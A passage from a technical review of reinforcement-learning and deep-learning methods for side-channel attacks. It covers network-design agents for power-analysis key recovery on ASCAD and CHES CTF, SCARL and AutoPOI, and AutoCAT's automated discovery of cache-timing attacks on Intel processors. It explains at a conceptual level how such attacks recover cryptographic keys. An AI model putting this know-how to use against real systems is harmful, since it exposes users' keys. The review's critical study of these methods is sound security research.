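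On ASCAD, the agent slightly outperformed Bayesian optimisation for the fixed key with Hamming weight labels, but did much worse for random keys with the same labels. With identity labels, the order was reversed. The ensemble beat both on random keys, though it had the advantage of pooling several networks.

The agent's networks stand out for their small size. One has 1,282 parameters, a fifth as many as the network by Wouters and colleagues, but needs about 40 more traces. The small size is partly due to the search space, which allows at most 30 neurons in a fully connected layer. *The Circle of DL-SCA* (Wu, 2023) gives a range of up to 1,024 neurons per layer for perceptrons in the Bayesian search, which did not reward small networks. Rijsdijk and colleagues concede that the size comparison is not entirely fair.

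### How much the agent learned

The agent chooses at random at first, so the opening phase of each search is also a random search over the same options. In the fixed-key run with Hamming weight labels, the average reward was 0.046 in this phase and about 0.41 at the end, when only one choice in ten was random.

For comparison with the starting figure, a network that always answers "weight 4" has an accuracy of 27%, which on its own gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.27 / 3, or about 0.046. The typical random network had probably learned nothing about the key, while the typical late network had learned something useful. In this run the agent clearly became better at avoiding bad designs.

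An attacker, however, uses only the best network from a search, and the average doesn't show how good that network is, because a random search can produce thousands of useless networks and one excellent one. Showing that learning helped would require comparing the best network from a full Q-learning search with the best from an equally long random search. Rijsdijk and colleagues plot the rewards of all networks and mark how random the agent was when it built each one, but they give no trace count for the best network of the random phase. They acknowledge that random search sometimes finds good networks but prefer the agent because it is more dependable.

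The agent also did not learn reliably in every run. With identity labels on the fixed key, the average reward showed no clear trend until the last iterations. With identity labels on random keys, the small-network search got worse after about 2,200 networks. The researchers concluded that it was stuck in a local optimum, a design that small changes can't improve even though better designs exist. The average reward rose steadily in both CHES CTF runs.

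The misaligned traces were the hardest case. The average reward stayed roughly flat, and in one run it fell at the end. Rijsdijk and colleagues explain that very few networks in the search space do well on these traces, so the agent has few successes to learn from. One of these searches still found the network that needed 1,592 traces, fewer than the hand-designed network needed. If the agent's choices were not improving, that result probably came more from the number of networks it tried than from Q-learning.

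The table also shows that the plain search did not always find the best network available to it. Both versions of the search used the same menu, so the plain version could have built any network that the small-network version found. For the fixed key with Hamming weight labels, the plain version's best network needed 1,246 traces, while the small-network version found one that needed 906. For misaligned traces with identity labels, the counts were 443 and 313. Rewarding small size may have steered the agent towards a better part of the search space, as the researchers believe, or the difference may be luck. They report only one search per setting, which isn't enough to tell. Even a single network gives different counts when it is retrained from new random starting weights.

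### Traces with a known key

The reward depends on the rank of the true key, so computing it requires traces whose key is known. An attacker with a clone of the target device has plenty of these. Rijsdijk and colleagues, however, took their validation traces from the attack set, which represents the target device. For CHES CTF, they used 2,500 of the 5,000 attack traces.

Gupta, Drees and Hüllermeier, in *Automated Side-Channel Attacks using Black-Box Neural Architecture Search*, object to this practice, which they also find in *I Choose You*. If labeled traces from the target guide the search, the chosen network may suit those traces in particular, making the reported count better than a real attacker could expect. A real attacker doesn't know the target's key and so can't choose a network this way. The published counts may still be right, but the experiments can't rule out that they overstate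 the attack's performance. A simple remedy is to hold back part of the clone's traces and compute the reward on those.

Gupta and colleagues also used Q-learning to design networks, but chose accuracy as the measure to maximize. With Hamming weight labels, many of the networks they found output 4 for every input. Rijsdijk and colleagues' design is better on this point because its reward, based on guessing entropy, is almost zero for such networks.

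### Bayesian optimisation and Hyperband

Bayesian optimisation also learns from the networks it has tried, but it has no agent that builds them step by step. It treats a complete set of design choices as one point and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried point and the uncertainty of that prediction. In the version Wu describes, lower scores are better, and the next point to try is the one with the lowest value of

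μ − 2.6σ

where μ is the predicted score and σ the uncertainty. Suppose one design has a prediction of 50 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a prediction of 60 with an uncertainty of 10. The values are 44.8 and 34, so the search tries the second design, which looks worse but might turn out much better.

Wu's search tried 200 networks, trained each for ten passes through the data, and finished within ten hours on one graphics card. The Q-learning search tried 2,700 networks and used two cards of the same model for about 100 hours, or roughly 200 card-hours. The results in the table's Bayesian column therefore took at most about a twentieth of the computing time.

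The figures in that column also improved later. A 2024 comparison in *Train Wisely*, by Yap, Bhasin and Weissbart, cites the journal version of *I Choose You* and gives 447 traces for the fixed key with Hamming weight labels and 120 with identity labels, instead of 965 and 155. The agent therefore no longer has its narrow lead in the first case. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, random search also found networks that performed well, which suggested to them that the public data sets are relatively easy to break.

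Hyperband saves time differently, by stopping early on networks that start badly. Yap and colleagues give an example with 27 networks, each of which gets 18 units of training. The best nine start again with 54 units, the best three of those with 162, and the winner with 486. Each round uses 486 units, for a total of 1,944, while training all 27 networks to the end would take 13,122. Like any brief training, this risks eliminating networks that learn late. Hyperband reduces the risk by repeating the procedure with fewer networks and longer first rounds.

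Studies of these methods disagree about which works best. Gupta and colleagues compared random, greedy, Hyperband and Bayesian search on ten data sets, with the same limit of 1,000 networks for each. They had planned to compare seven training objectives, but a software bug made all seven runs of each search use the same one. With identity labels, the share of successful attacks ranged from around 20% for Bayesian search to around 70% for random search, with Hyperband in between. In *Automatic hyperparameter tuning with hyperband for side-channel analysis in deep learning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2024) instead found that Hyperband tuned networks better than both Bayesian and random search and took less than half the time.

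Searches that test the same number of networks can also differ widely in computing time. When Gupta and colleagues repeated one experiment on a gaming PC, random search took 22 hours, Bayesian search about ten and Hyperband less than four. The repeated runs also showed that, on some data sets, splitting the same traces differently into training and validation parts could make a search's best network much worse than the hand-designed ones instead of better.

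None of the four strategies was reinforcement learning, but the random search results can be roughly compared with those from Q-learning. On the fixed-key traces with identity labels, the networks from random search needed 128 traces on average, and the best Q-learning network needed 202. Gupta and colleagues tried fewer networks and did not use the attack traces to choose among them. On random keys, their average was 2,930 traces, against 490 for Q-learning, but Gupta and colleagues trained on a quarter as many traces and counted each failed attack as needing all the available traces. They also searched a different set of network options, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the search strategy.

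### The missing comparison

Yap and colleagues combined Bayesian optimisation, which proposed two thirds of the networks, with Hyperband, which decided how long to train them. Their best network for CHES CTF needed 82 traces and had 3,645 parameters, while the Q-learning agent's network needed 122 traces and was about nine times as large. The search took up to 45 hours on one older graphics card, though a search of about four hours had already found a network that needed 101 traces. They also recovered the CHES CTF key with identity labels, using 2,523 traces, where Rijsdijk and colleagues had found no good network.

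The agent did better than the combined method on other data. For random keys with identity labels, it needed 490 traces and the combined method needed 1,568. On misaligned traces, the agent's plain version needed 443 with identity labels and 1,592 with Hamming weight labels, while the combined method needed 1,311 and 2,469. The agent's average reward hardly changed in those runs, so its advantage may come from the options available to it or the number of networks it tried. Yap and colleagues caution that search spaces differ between studies, and their own search also computed its scores on attack traces.

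Evolutionary methods are also competitive. Yap and colleagues list one by Acharya and colleagues that, with identity labels, needed 130 traces for the fixed key and 120 for random keys, fewer than the agent needed in both cases. It is a different kind of attack, however, because it trains a separate network for every possible value of the key byte. Schijlen (2023) used a genetic algorithm to design convolutional networks and reports results comparable to the best earlier ones on misaligned, masked traces.

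*HyperDrive* (Ma, 2024), a master's thesis on a variant of Hyperband, argues that random search tends to be good enough for public data sets, that noisy real devices will need something better, and that reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms require more computation. The Q-learning experiments offer little evidence that an agent would justify the extra computation on such devices, because it learned least on the misaligned traces, the hardest in the experiments.

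None of these studies compares Q-learning with another search method on the same search space and with the same computing time. The closest comparison is with the random phase of the Q-learning search, and it covers only the average network. The experiments show that an automated search can find small networks that recover keys from masked chips, but not that reinforcement learning finds them faster than random or Bayesian search would.

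## SCARL and AutoPOI: agents that work on the traces themselves

The agents in SCARL (2020) and AutoPOI (2023) work directly on the traces, unlike the Q-learning agent. SCARL sorts traces from the target into groups and needs neither a clone nor labels. AutoPOI relies on a clone, and its agent picks the parts of each trace that a template attack should use.

### Sorting traces without labels

SCARL attacks Ascon, a cipher for small devices. Ascon encrypts a message and adds a tag that exposes tampering. The US standards agency NIST selected it in 2023 as its standard for lightweight cryptography. Ascon first fills a 320-bit internal state with a public constant, the 128-bit key and a nonce. The nonce is a number that changes with every message, and the attacker is assumed to know it. The state then passes through 64 S-boxes, each of which takes one bit of the constant, two of the key and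 two of the nonce, so an attacker can search for the key a few bits at a time.

Ramezanpour and colleagues first process the traces with an autoencoder, a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Training needs no labels because the correct output is the trace itself. The list is normally much shorter than the input, so the network has to keep the broad shape and drop random fluctuations. SCARL uses 150 features, while one S-box operation covers 125 samples plus a margin for uncertain timing, so it may compress the traces very little. The rebuilt traces still lost their fastest fluctuations. Each feature can also combine information from many samples, whereas the classical attacks test every sample separately.

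An actor-critic agent then assigns each trace to one of two groups on the basis of its features. Its reward is

r = largest difference between the groups' average features − penalty for uneven groups

If the groups hold shares p and 1 − p of the traces, the penalty is −1 − ½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p). It is 0 for an even split, about 0.03 for 60 to 40 and 0.74 for 90 to 10. Without the penalty, the agent could earn a high reward by putting a few unusual traces in their own group. At first, the groups in the experiment were uneven and the total reward was negative. After about 300 training steps, the groups were even and the reward was stable.

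The reward doesn't depend on the key, so an attacker can compute it without knowing the device's key. But this also means the agent may group the traces by something unrelated to the key, such as the activity of the chip's clock and control circuits, which also affects power consumption.

### The assumption that links the groups to the key

To connect the groups to the key, Ramezanpour and colleagues go through the key candidates one by one. For each candidate they calculate the five output bits of the S-box for every trace, and fit a formula that predicts the trace's group from those bits:

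L = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α₅x₅ + α₁₂x₁x₂ + … + α₁₂₃₄₅x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅

Besides the constant, the formula has 31 terms, one for each bit and one for each product of two or more bits. The researchers keep only the 15 terms with one or two bits and regroup the traces by this shorter formula's predictions. The candidate that produces the largest difference in any one feature ranks first.

This step assumes that power consumption depends mainly on single bits and pairs of bits. The Hamming weight model is a special case in which the five single-bit terms have equal weight and all other terms have zero weight. SCARL therefore does have a leakage model, though a much looser one than classical attacks use.

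The method has to drop the higher terms to work. With the key fixed, one S-box has only four possible outputs, one for each combination of its two nonce bits. The full formula has enough coefficients to match any grouping of these outputs for every key candidate, so a good fit would not favour the right one. The candidates differ in how much of the match remains after the higher terms are dropped. On a chip that leaks mainly through combinations of three or more bits, SCARL's ranking would not favour the true key.

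### One cipher on one board

The experiment used an Artix-7 FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure as almost any digital circuit. The Ascon circuit has one physical S-box, which performs the 64 operations at one per clock cycle. Ramezanpour and colleagues attacked two S-box operations together, which depend on four key bits and so leave 16 candidates. The true candidate ranked first once they had measurements from 24,000 encryptions.

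They compared SCARL with two classical methods. Differential power analysis divides the traces into two groups according to a leakage model and compares the averages, while correlation power analysis measures the correlation between the model's predictions and each sample. Both failed with 40,000 encryptions. (The abstract gives more than 40,000 traces, but each encryption supplied one trace for each of the two S-boxes.) Differential analysis with the Hamming weight model ranked seven wrong candidates above the true one. Correlation analysis with a model based only on the most significant output bit came closer, ranking two wrong candidates above the true one and a third level with it.

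The classical attacks applied only these two leakage models to single samples, while SCARL used features drawn from many samples. The comparison therefore can't show whether SCARL's advantage came from the autoencoder, the looser leakage model or the agent. A test with an ordinary clustering algorithm in place of the agent would have helped, but the researchers report none.

Classical analysis can still break Ascon hardware. *Active and Passive Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks on Ascon* (Ramezanpour, Abdulgadir and colleagues, 2020) mentions that Samwel and Daemen had already recovered an Ascon key with differential power analysis. Their attack used the power drawn when the chip stores a value in memory, not when it computes the S-box.

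The same paper repeats the 24,000-trace result, but it shares three authors with the original and describes the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. Both papers report recovering the entire 128-bit key, although the published ranking covers only the four key bits that enter the first two S-boxes. Recovering the remaining bits would not require new measurements, because every recording contains all 64 S-box operations. At the reported eight minutes per pair of S-boxes, computing the whole key would take a little over four hours.

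The laboratory conditions were also favourable. The oscilloscope shared a clock with the board, and the attackers knew roughly when each S-box operation took place. They widened the time windows to show that SCARL tolerates some misalignment, but they describe no test against masking. The experiment shows that an attack without labels can work on one circuit, but it gives little basis for predicting how well the attack would work on another cipher, chip or level of protection.

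Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) complain that some deep learning proposals in this field lack a thorough analysis of their limits or of what they add to classical statistics. Their example is a different unsupervised attack, but the complaint also applies to SCARL.

### Ascon on microcontrollers

Later attacks on Ascon need far fewer traces. In *One for All, All for Ascon*, Rezaeezade, Basurto-Becerra and colleagues attacked two software versions on a 32-bit microcontroller, one unprotected and one masked. For each key byte, they trained 50 randomly chosen networks and combined the predictions of the best five. The attack on the unprotected version needed about 100 traces with perceptrons and around 1,000 with convolutional networks. The attack on the masked version needed fewer than 3,000.

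Combining networks helped most on the masked version. The attack targeted eight bytes, half the key. The best single perceptron recovered two of them, while five perceptrons combined recovered seven. Five convolutional networks combined also recovered seven but missed a different byte, so recovering all eight took both kinds of network. Rezaeezade and colleagues explain how an attacker could then attack the other half of the key, but their experiments cover only these eight bytes.

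The 240-fold difference in trace counts doesn't measure how efficient supervised learning is relative to SCARL, because the supervised networks had first learned from 50,000 traces with known keys, which aren't included in the 100. SCARL had no such traces. The signal and noise also differ between the devices, since software on a microcontroller handles Ascon's state in 32-bit pieces over many instructions, while the FPGA computes one S-box per clock cycle in dedicated logic. Rezaeezade and colleagues list SCARL as related work but don't run it on their traces, and the original SCARL experiment doesn't include a supervised attack on the FPGA. Only a test of both methods on the same traces would show which needs less data.

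Nathanael Mohanu's *Side-Channel Analysis of the PROACT Chip Prototype* (2026) covers hardware closer to SCARL's, an Ascon co-processor on an FPGA. Mohanu measured the co-processor's power consumption and used standard statistical tests to check whether it depends on the data. These tests can detect leakage but don't recover a key, so they provide no trace count to compare with SCARL's.

### Choosing points of interest

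AutoPOI addresses a narrower problem, the choice of points of interest for a template attack. The usual methods either select samples or combine them.

Two common methods score every sample and keep the highest-scoring ones. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variation between class averages by the variation within each class. The sum of squared t-differences (SOST) adds up the squared differences between all pairs of class averages, scaled by the noise. Both methods depend on differences between the class averages, which perfect masking removes.

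Principal component analysis (PCA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), both of which Deepak and colleagues used on SNOW-V, instead combine all the samples. Of the two, only LDA takes the class labels into account. A triplet network learns a more flexible combination. It receives three traces at a time, an anchor a, a trace p of the same class and a trace n of another class, and training reduces

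max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0)

where d is the distance between two outputs of the network. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and the distances are 0.5 to the trace of the same class and 0.7 to the other. The loss is 0.2, so training pushes the two classes further apart. If the second distance were 1.0, the loss would be zero and the network would leave this triplet alone.

Any of these methods can prepare data for a template attack on a masked chip. Even if the class averages are identical, the way two samples vary together still differs between classes, and a template's covariance matrix can capture that difference.

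### How AutoPOI chooses

Remmerswaal and colleagues divide each trace into short regions to capture leakage that spreads over neighbouring samples. One PPO agent selects regions one at a time until it has filled a quota. A second PPO agent then builds a triplet network, layer by layer, that condenses the selected regions into 8 to 64 values for use in a template attack. Both agents receive the same reward, a version of the Q-learning reward based only on guessing entropy and the number of traces.

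The quota shrinks during training, which lets the agent try many regions early and then concentrate on a few. In an example from Remmerswaal and colleagues, it starts at 1,000 regions and decays exponentially towards a minimum of 100, reaching 367 after 500 episodes. They ran 1,000 episodes for each data set, which took 8 to 12 hours.

The table shows the number of attack traces each method needed, averaged over 100 attacks. AES_HD contains measurements from an unprotected AES circuit on an FPGA, and the other sets are the masked ones described earlier. ">5,000" means the attack did not succeed with the traces available.

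| Traces and leakage model | SOST | Signal-to-noise | PCA | LDA | Triplet network | AutoPOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES_HD, Hamming distance | >5,000 | 1,094 | 2,513 | 1,104 | 1,664 | 990 |
| CHES CTF, Hamming weight | 4,510 | >5,000 | >5,000 | >5,000 | >5,000 | 1,830 |
| ASCAD fixed key, Hamming weight | 4,522 | 1,184 | 203 | >5,000 | 194 | 193 |
| ASCAD random keys, Hamming weight | >5,000 | >5,000 | 452 | >5,000 | 164 | 1,499 |
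| ASCAD fixed key, identity | >5,000 | >5,000 | 436 | >5,000 | 158 | 180 |
| ASCAD random keys, identity | >5,000 | >5,000 | >5,000 | >5,000 | >5,000 | >5,000 |

AutoPOI succeeded in five of the six settings, more than any other method, and it was the only one to recover the key from all four data sets with Hamming weight or distance labels. This consistency is its main strength. Its lead on the fixed-key ASCAD set is a single trace, too small to matter in practice, and on AES_HD it needed about 10% fewer traces than simple selection by signal-to-noise ratio.

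The large gain is on CHES CTF, but the triplet network ran there with settings from its original paper, whereas AutoPOI had 1,000 attempts to adapt a network to the data. Neural networks do much better on this data set than any of these template attacks. The network that the Q-learning agent designed, for example, needed 122 traces.

On random-key ASCAD, AutoPOI needed about nine times as many traces as the plain triplet network, possibly because the agent threw away useful samples. In the master's thesis behind the article, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Profiled Side-Channel Attacks* (Remmerswaal, 2022), random-key ASCAD was the only data set on which a larger quota of regions improved the result.

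### What the agent contributed

The thesis includes a test that the article leaves out. Remmerswaal removed the condensing network and ran the template attack directly on the regions that the agent had chosen. The attack did not recover the key from any of the four data sets. On AES_HD, the chosen regions contained no meaningful information about the key, although two samples picked by signal-to-noise ratio were enough for a successful attack. The test may understate the value of the agent's selections, because template attacks handle large numbers of raw samples badly. Still, it suggests that much of the original attack's success came from the condensing network. Running a tuned network on randomly chosen regions would show what the selection adds, but neither publication reports such a test.

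The evidence that the agent learned is also weak. Remmerswaal and colleagues plot the highest reward so far against the number of episodes and take its rise as a sign of learning, but this maximum can never fall and would also rise if the agent chose at random. The thesis plots average rewards, which are more informative. On AES_HD the highest averages came near the beginning of training, and on CHES CTF the average stayed roughly level. Only the two ASCAD sets showed some improvement. Remmerswaal attributes the difficulty partly to the number of choices. With 1,000 regions, each starts with about a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, and the probabilities remained low even after training.

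Some of the trace counts may also be optimistic. For ASCAD, Remmerswaal and colleagues describe using 5,000 traces to compute the reward and another 5,000 for the final test. For AES_HD, they describe 45,000 training traces and 5,000 each for reward and test, but the collection they cite has only 50,000, so some traces must have been used twice. They don't make clear whether the reward and test traces for CHES CTF were separate.

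The Hamming weight results for the two ASCAD sets are 193 and 1,499 in both the thesis and the article, although the two describe different training settings. The article probably reuses these figures from the thesis, which mentions only one set of 5,000 attack traces. The other two results are lower in the article, falling from 1,430 to 990 on AES_HD and from 3,962 to 1,830 on CHES CTF.

### Is a window of 5,000 samples realistic?

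Remmerswaal and colleagues criticise the usual ASCAD windows of 700 or 1,400 samples as unrealistically narrow and use 5,000 instead. This makes the search harder, since most of the added samples are irrelevant. But the window still covers only 5% of the full fixed-key trace and 2% of the random-key trace.

The window's position matters more than its width. For random keys, the researchers used the signal-to-noise ratio of the S-box output to extend the published window around the point where the chip processes the third key byte. Remmerswaal describes both ASCAD windows as centred on the published ones, which their creators had placed with knowledge of the masks. In the thesis, neither window shows a clear peak when the signal-to-noise ratio is calculated without the masks, so an attacker who could not read them would have had no such peak to centre the window on.

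The agent thus had to find the leakage within a window already known to contain it. This is a reasonable task for an evaluator with access to the source code and the random numbers. Perin and colleagues likewise compare trimmed traces to a worst-case evaluation in which the masks are known during profiling. An outside attacker might roughly locate the first round by inspecting the trace, but AutoPOI's results don't show how well it would work with a window chosen that way.

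Using the full traces would also make the agent's task much larger. With the thesis's regions of five samples, the fixed-key traces would have 20,000 regions and the random-key traces 50,000, compared with 1,000 in the experiment. Remmerswaal and colleagues also leave tests with misaligned traces and added noise to future work.

### Work since 2023

Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of AutoPOI or another reinforcement learning agent for choosing points of interest. Much of the field has moved towards networks that make this choice unnecessary. In *SoK* (2025), Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek review deep learning attacks and report that the best ones break several targets with a single trace and little data preparation. They also find that fully reproducing published results is difficult and requires a careful experimental setup.

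Long traces are still a problem for some of these networks. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes TransNet, a transformer that tolerates misaligned traces and works against masking but scales poorly to long traces, and EstraNet, its more efficient successor. Designers need to know where a chip leaks even if a network can attack the whole trace, so researchers have turned to other kinds of learning to locate the leakage. *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (2024) uses adversarial training, and Gammell and colleagues pursue the same goal.

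Simple selection is also still used where individual moments in a trace leak information. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a neural network's weights, rather than a cipher key, from a chip's power consumption. The attack correlates each of the first 1,000 samples with the Hamming weight of an intermediate result and keeps five that are at least 20 samples apart.

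## AutoCAT: an agent that searches for cache-timing attacks

The agents described so far help to prepare an analysis of power or field measurements. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gave an agent control of the attack itself. The agent runs a program on the same processor as a victim program and tries to infer which memory address the victim used. This kind of cache-timing attack requires only permission to run ordinary software on the machine, without a probe or oscilloscope.

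### How a cache reveals memory use

A processor can use data much faster than main memory can supply it, so it keeps copies of some data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues (2019) explain the usual layout in *CacheQuery*. Main memory consists of equal blocks, often of 64 bytes, and each cache line holds one block. The lines form sets, and a block's address determines its set. A cache with eight lines per set is an eight-way cache. If the block the processor needs is already in the cache (a hit), it gets the data quickly. Otherwise (a miss), it fetches the block from slower memory, and if the set is full, the new block replaces an old one chosen by the replacement policy. One common policy, LRU, replaces the least recently used block.

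Operating systems prevent programs from reading each other's memory, but the programs still compete for space in the same caches. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (Nakanishi and Akiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cache that has four sets and assigns addresses to them in rotation, so that addresses 0, 4 and 8 share a set. An attacker loads address 0 and loads it again a little later. If the second load is slow, another program has probably used an address divisible by 4 in the meantime. The attacker learns roughly where in memory the other program was working without seeing any of its data.

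That can be enough to expose a key. A program that computes AES with a lookup table reads the S-box at a position that depends on a plaintext byte and a key byte. A 256-byte table fills four 64-byte blocks, so an attacker who knows the plaintext and learns which block the program read first can narrow that key byte from 256 candidates to 64. Nakanishi and Akiyama note that repeated attacks can reconstruct the whole key. Up-to-date software no longer has this leak. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) complain in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* that researchers still use such long-patched weaknesses as standard tests.

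A person designing an attack has to know how the cache behaves, but manufacturers rarely publish their replacement policies. Some attacks also depend on the policy's internal record of which blocks a program used recently. An attacker has to infer that record from a long series of accesses because they can't time it directly. Luo and colleagues wanted an agent that could work out such a series by trial and error.

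### The guessing game

At the start of each episode, the environment picks a secret address at random from those the victim can use. The agent can load one of its own addresses, let the victim run, or guess the secret, which ends the episode. Some set-ups also let it flush an address from the cache. When the victim runs, it loads the secret address. In a simpler version, the victim either loads one fixed address or does nothing, and the agent has to guess which.

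The agent sees whether each of its own loads was a hit or a miss, but not how long the victim's load took. A single hit or miss reveals little, so the agent's input also includes its recent actions, their timings, the step number and whether the victim has run yet. A small transformer, trained with PPO, processes this history. The agent receives no description of the cache and no examples of known attacks, but the researchers decide which addresses it may use and whether it may flush.

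A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and every other action costs 0.01. If the agent takes n actions before guessing and is right with probability p, its average reward is

R = p − (1 − p) − 0.01n = 2p − 1 − 0.01n

A blind guess yields an average reward of 0 with two possibilities and -0.5 with four. An attack that always works and takes seven actions yields 0.93. An additional action increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than half a percentage point, so the reward favors short attacks. Episodes that run too long receive a large penalty.

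### Seventeen simulated caches

Luo and colleagues tried the agent on 17 simulated set-ups, and it found a working attack in every one. The set-ups differed in the number of cache sets and ways, and in whether the attacker and victim shared memory. Three included a prefetcher, which loads blocks before a program requests them and so disturbs the pattern that an attacker wants to read. Two modelled a pair of processor cores with private caches and a larger shared one.

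All 17 attacks belonged to known families or combined them. In each of the six set-ups that allowed flushing, for example, the agent used the flush instruction in a way that researchers had described years earlier. But it found these methods without being shown them, and it sometimes improved on the textbook version. When the secret could be in any of four sets, the agent checked only three and ruled the fourth in or out by elimination. In larger set-ups, its attacks could contain unnecessary steps because training had settled on a solution that worked but wasn't the shortest.

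The agent also rediscovered a weakness that other researchers had reported in the partition-locked cache, which lets a program lock its blocks so that no other program can push them out. An earlier formal analysis had concluded that this design was secure if the two programs shared no memory, but its model left out the replacement policy's record of recent use. In a simulated four-way cache, the victim's locked block stayed in place, but using it changed that record, which later affected the attacker's blocks. The agent needed about five times as much training as on the same cache without locking.

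Random replacement was harder, because no fixed series of actions always works. With a penalty of 0.02 per action, the agent guessed correctly in 98 of 100 test runs and took about 16 steps. With a penalty of 0.005, it guessed correctly in 94 and took about 19 steps. The longer attacks were no more accurate in these figures, although Luo and colleagues describe the penalty as setting a trade-off between length and accuracy. The difference of four runs in 100 may be due to chance.

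AutoCAT calculates that random search would find one classic attack on an eight-way cache set about once in 20 million sequences, or after about 369 million steps, and reports that its agent needs about one million steps. The random-search figure comes from a formula rather than an experiment, and it counts only one type of attack although others would also work. Nakanishi and Akiyama later ran AutoCAT's public code on the same 17 set-ups and needed 11.4 million actions on average for one of the eight-way caches, about a thirtieth of the estimate for random search. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore stronger here than it was for designing neural networks, though nobody has compared the agent with a random search that accepts any working attack.

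### Three Intel processors

To test the agent on real hardware, Luo and colleagues connected it to three Intel processors through CacheQuery, a tool by Vila and colleagues that times accesses to a single cache set. They tried seven combinations of processor, cache level and number of ways. The agent had to determine whether the victim had used the set, and each attack it found gave the correct answer in at least 99.3% of 1,000 repetitions. In five of the seven cases, Intel had not officially documented the replacement policy.

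The agent found these attacks within several hours. Luo and colleagues write that reverse-engineering one replacement policy, by comparison, can take up to 100 hours, and someone then still has to design the attack. They cite *CacheQuery* for the 100 hours, but its method is largely automatic, so the figure is a poor measure of work by hand. The agent produces one working attack and no explanation of the cache, whereas Vila and colleagues, in *CacheQuery*, obtained a complete model of each policy they learned, including two that nobody had documented before. Such a model also helps engineers predict how long programs will run.

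The hardware test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Attacker and victim ran in a single process on the same core, and the experiment covered one cache set at a time. For the large third-level caches, Luo and colleagues used only four or eight ways. They say that prefetching and frequency scaling stayed on, as in normal use, but Vila and colleagues write that CacheQuery, the tool used in the test, switches both off during measurements to reduce noise. If it did so in this test, the conditions were less noisy than Luo and colleagues suggest.

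### A new attack, finished by hand

The best-known result came from a simulation in which the agent paid a penalty whenever the victim's own load missed the cache, because some detectors look for such misses. The agent found a series of actions that avoided these misses by combining ideas from two recently published attacks. Luo and colleagues recognised the combination and used part of it to build a regular, repeating attack, which they named StealthyStreamline. They then extended it by hand from the simulated four-way cache to the eight-way and 12-way caches of real processors. The abstract credits AutoCAT with discovering the attack, but people turned the agent's idea into an attack that ran on a real machine.

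Luo and colleagues measured StealthyStreamline as a covert channel, in which a sender and a receiver cooperate to pass a message through the cache. The table compares it with an earlier method that also uses the LRU record. Rates are in megabits per second, at an average error rate below 5%. The gains are the reported figures, which differ slightly from gains calculated from the rounded rates.

| Processor | Ways | Earlier method | StealthyStreamline | Gain |
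|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon E5-2687W v2 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 24% |
| Core i7-6700 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Core i5-11600K | 12 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 67% |
| Xeon W-1350P | 12 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 71% |

The gain is larger on the 12-way caches because the new method has to time a smaller share of its memory accesses there, and a timed access takes longer than an untimed one. A version that sent three bits at a time instead of two made too many errors.

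Covert-channel speed is a common but not very good benchmark in this field. Fayolle and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on attacks of this kind from 2014 to 2024 and found that 59 measured it. Fair comparison with earlier work was relevant to 52 of the papers, and 35 of those made unfair comparisons, usually by setting their own figures beside results from different machines. Luo and colleagues avoided this by running both methods on the same four processors. However, their error rate counts only flipped bits. Fayolle and colleagues point out that some papers also count lost and inserted bits, so a 5% error limit isn't always comparable across papers.

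A covert channel's speed is also weak evidence of how quickly an attacker could steal a secret from a program that isn't cooperating. In these tests, the sender and receiver ran within one process. The 71% is an improvement in signalling between them, and the tests did not recover a key from a victim.

### From an address to a key

AutoCAT's game leaves out much of what a real attacker has to do. The agent decides when the victim runs, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, whereas a real attacker has to work out when the victim is doing something worth observing. They also leave accurate timing, background noise and synchronisation to existing techniques. The game ends when the agent guesses an address, but a real attacker would still have to combine many such observations to recover a key.

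The simulated caches are tiny, with 4 to 16 lines, not counting the small private caches in the two-core set-ups. By comparison, one of the processors that Vila and colleagues studied has 512 lines in a first-level cache and 131,072 in the third level. Luo and colleagues argue that a few sets are enough because attacks usually exploit each set independently, and StealthyStreamline shows that an idea from a four-way cache can work on a larger one. But a person scaled up that idea, and Luo and colleagues leave open how well the agent itself would perform on large caches.

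Simplified environments are a common problem in this kind of research. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers, including AutoCAT, in *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*. They found an average of 5.8 methodological pitfalls per paper, with at least two in each. They chose not to publish ratings for individual papers, so the review doesn't show which problems they saw in AutoCAT.

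An older system recovered a full key using supervised learning instead of an agent. In *End-to-end automated cache-timing attack driven by Machine Learning*, Carré, Dyseryn and colleagues (2019) attacked ECDSA signatures in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They recovered the 256-bit private key from about 2,400 signatures without anyone having to inspect the measurements. People had already devised the method for collecting the timings and the mathematics that turns a few leaked bits per signature into a key. Between those two steps, a neural network inferred from the noisy timings which operations the program had performed.

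The network got the part that matters right in 95% to 97% of test traces. The final calculation tolerates almost no errors, so the system discarded about a third of the traces, those where the network wasn't confident enough. With the rest, the calculation found the key more than 99% of the time. Earlier attacks needed far fewer signatures. One needed only seven, but it assumed error-free readings, which Carré and colleagues say are difficult to get in practice.

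As in a profiling attack on power traces, the network first needed labeled examples from a similar processor. Carré and colleagues used 1,000 traces for training, another 1,000 for testing and 10,000 to set the confidence threshold. They name only one processor model, so the result doesn't show whether the trained network would work on another. The attack also depended on an old version of OpenSSL, because newer versions had already replaced the vulnerable signing code. Carré and colleagues present their work as a way of reading measurements, not as a new threat to the library.

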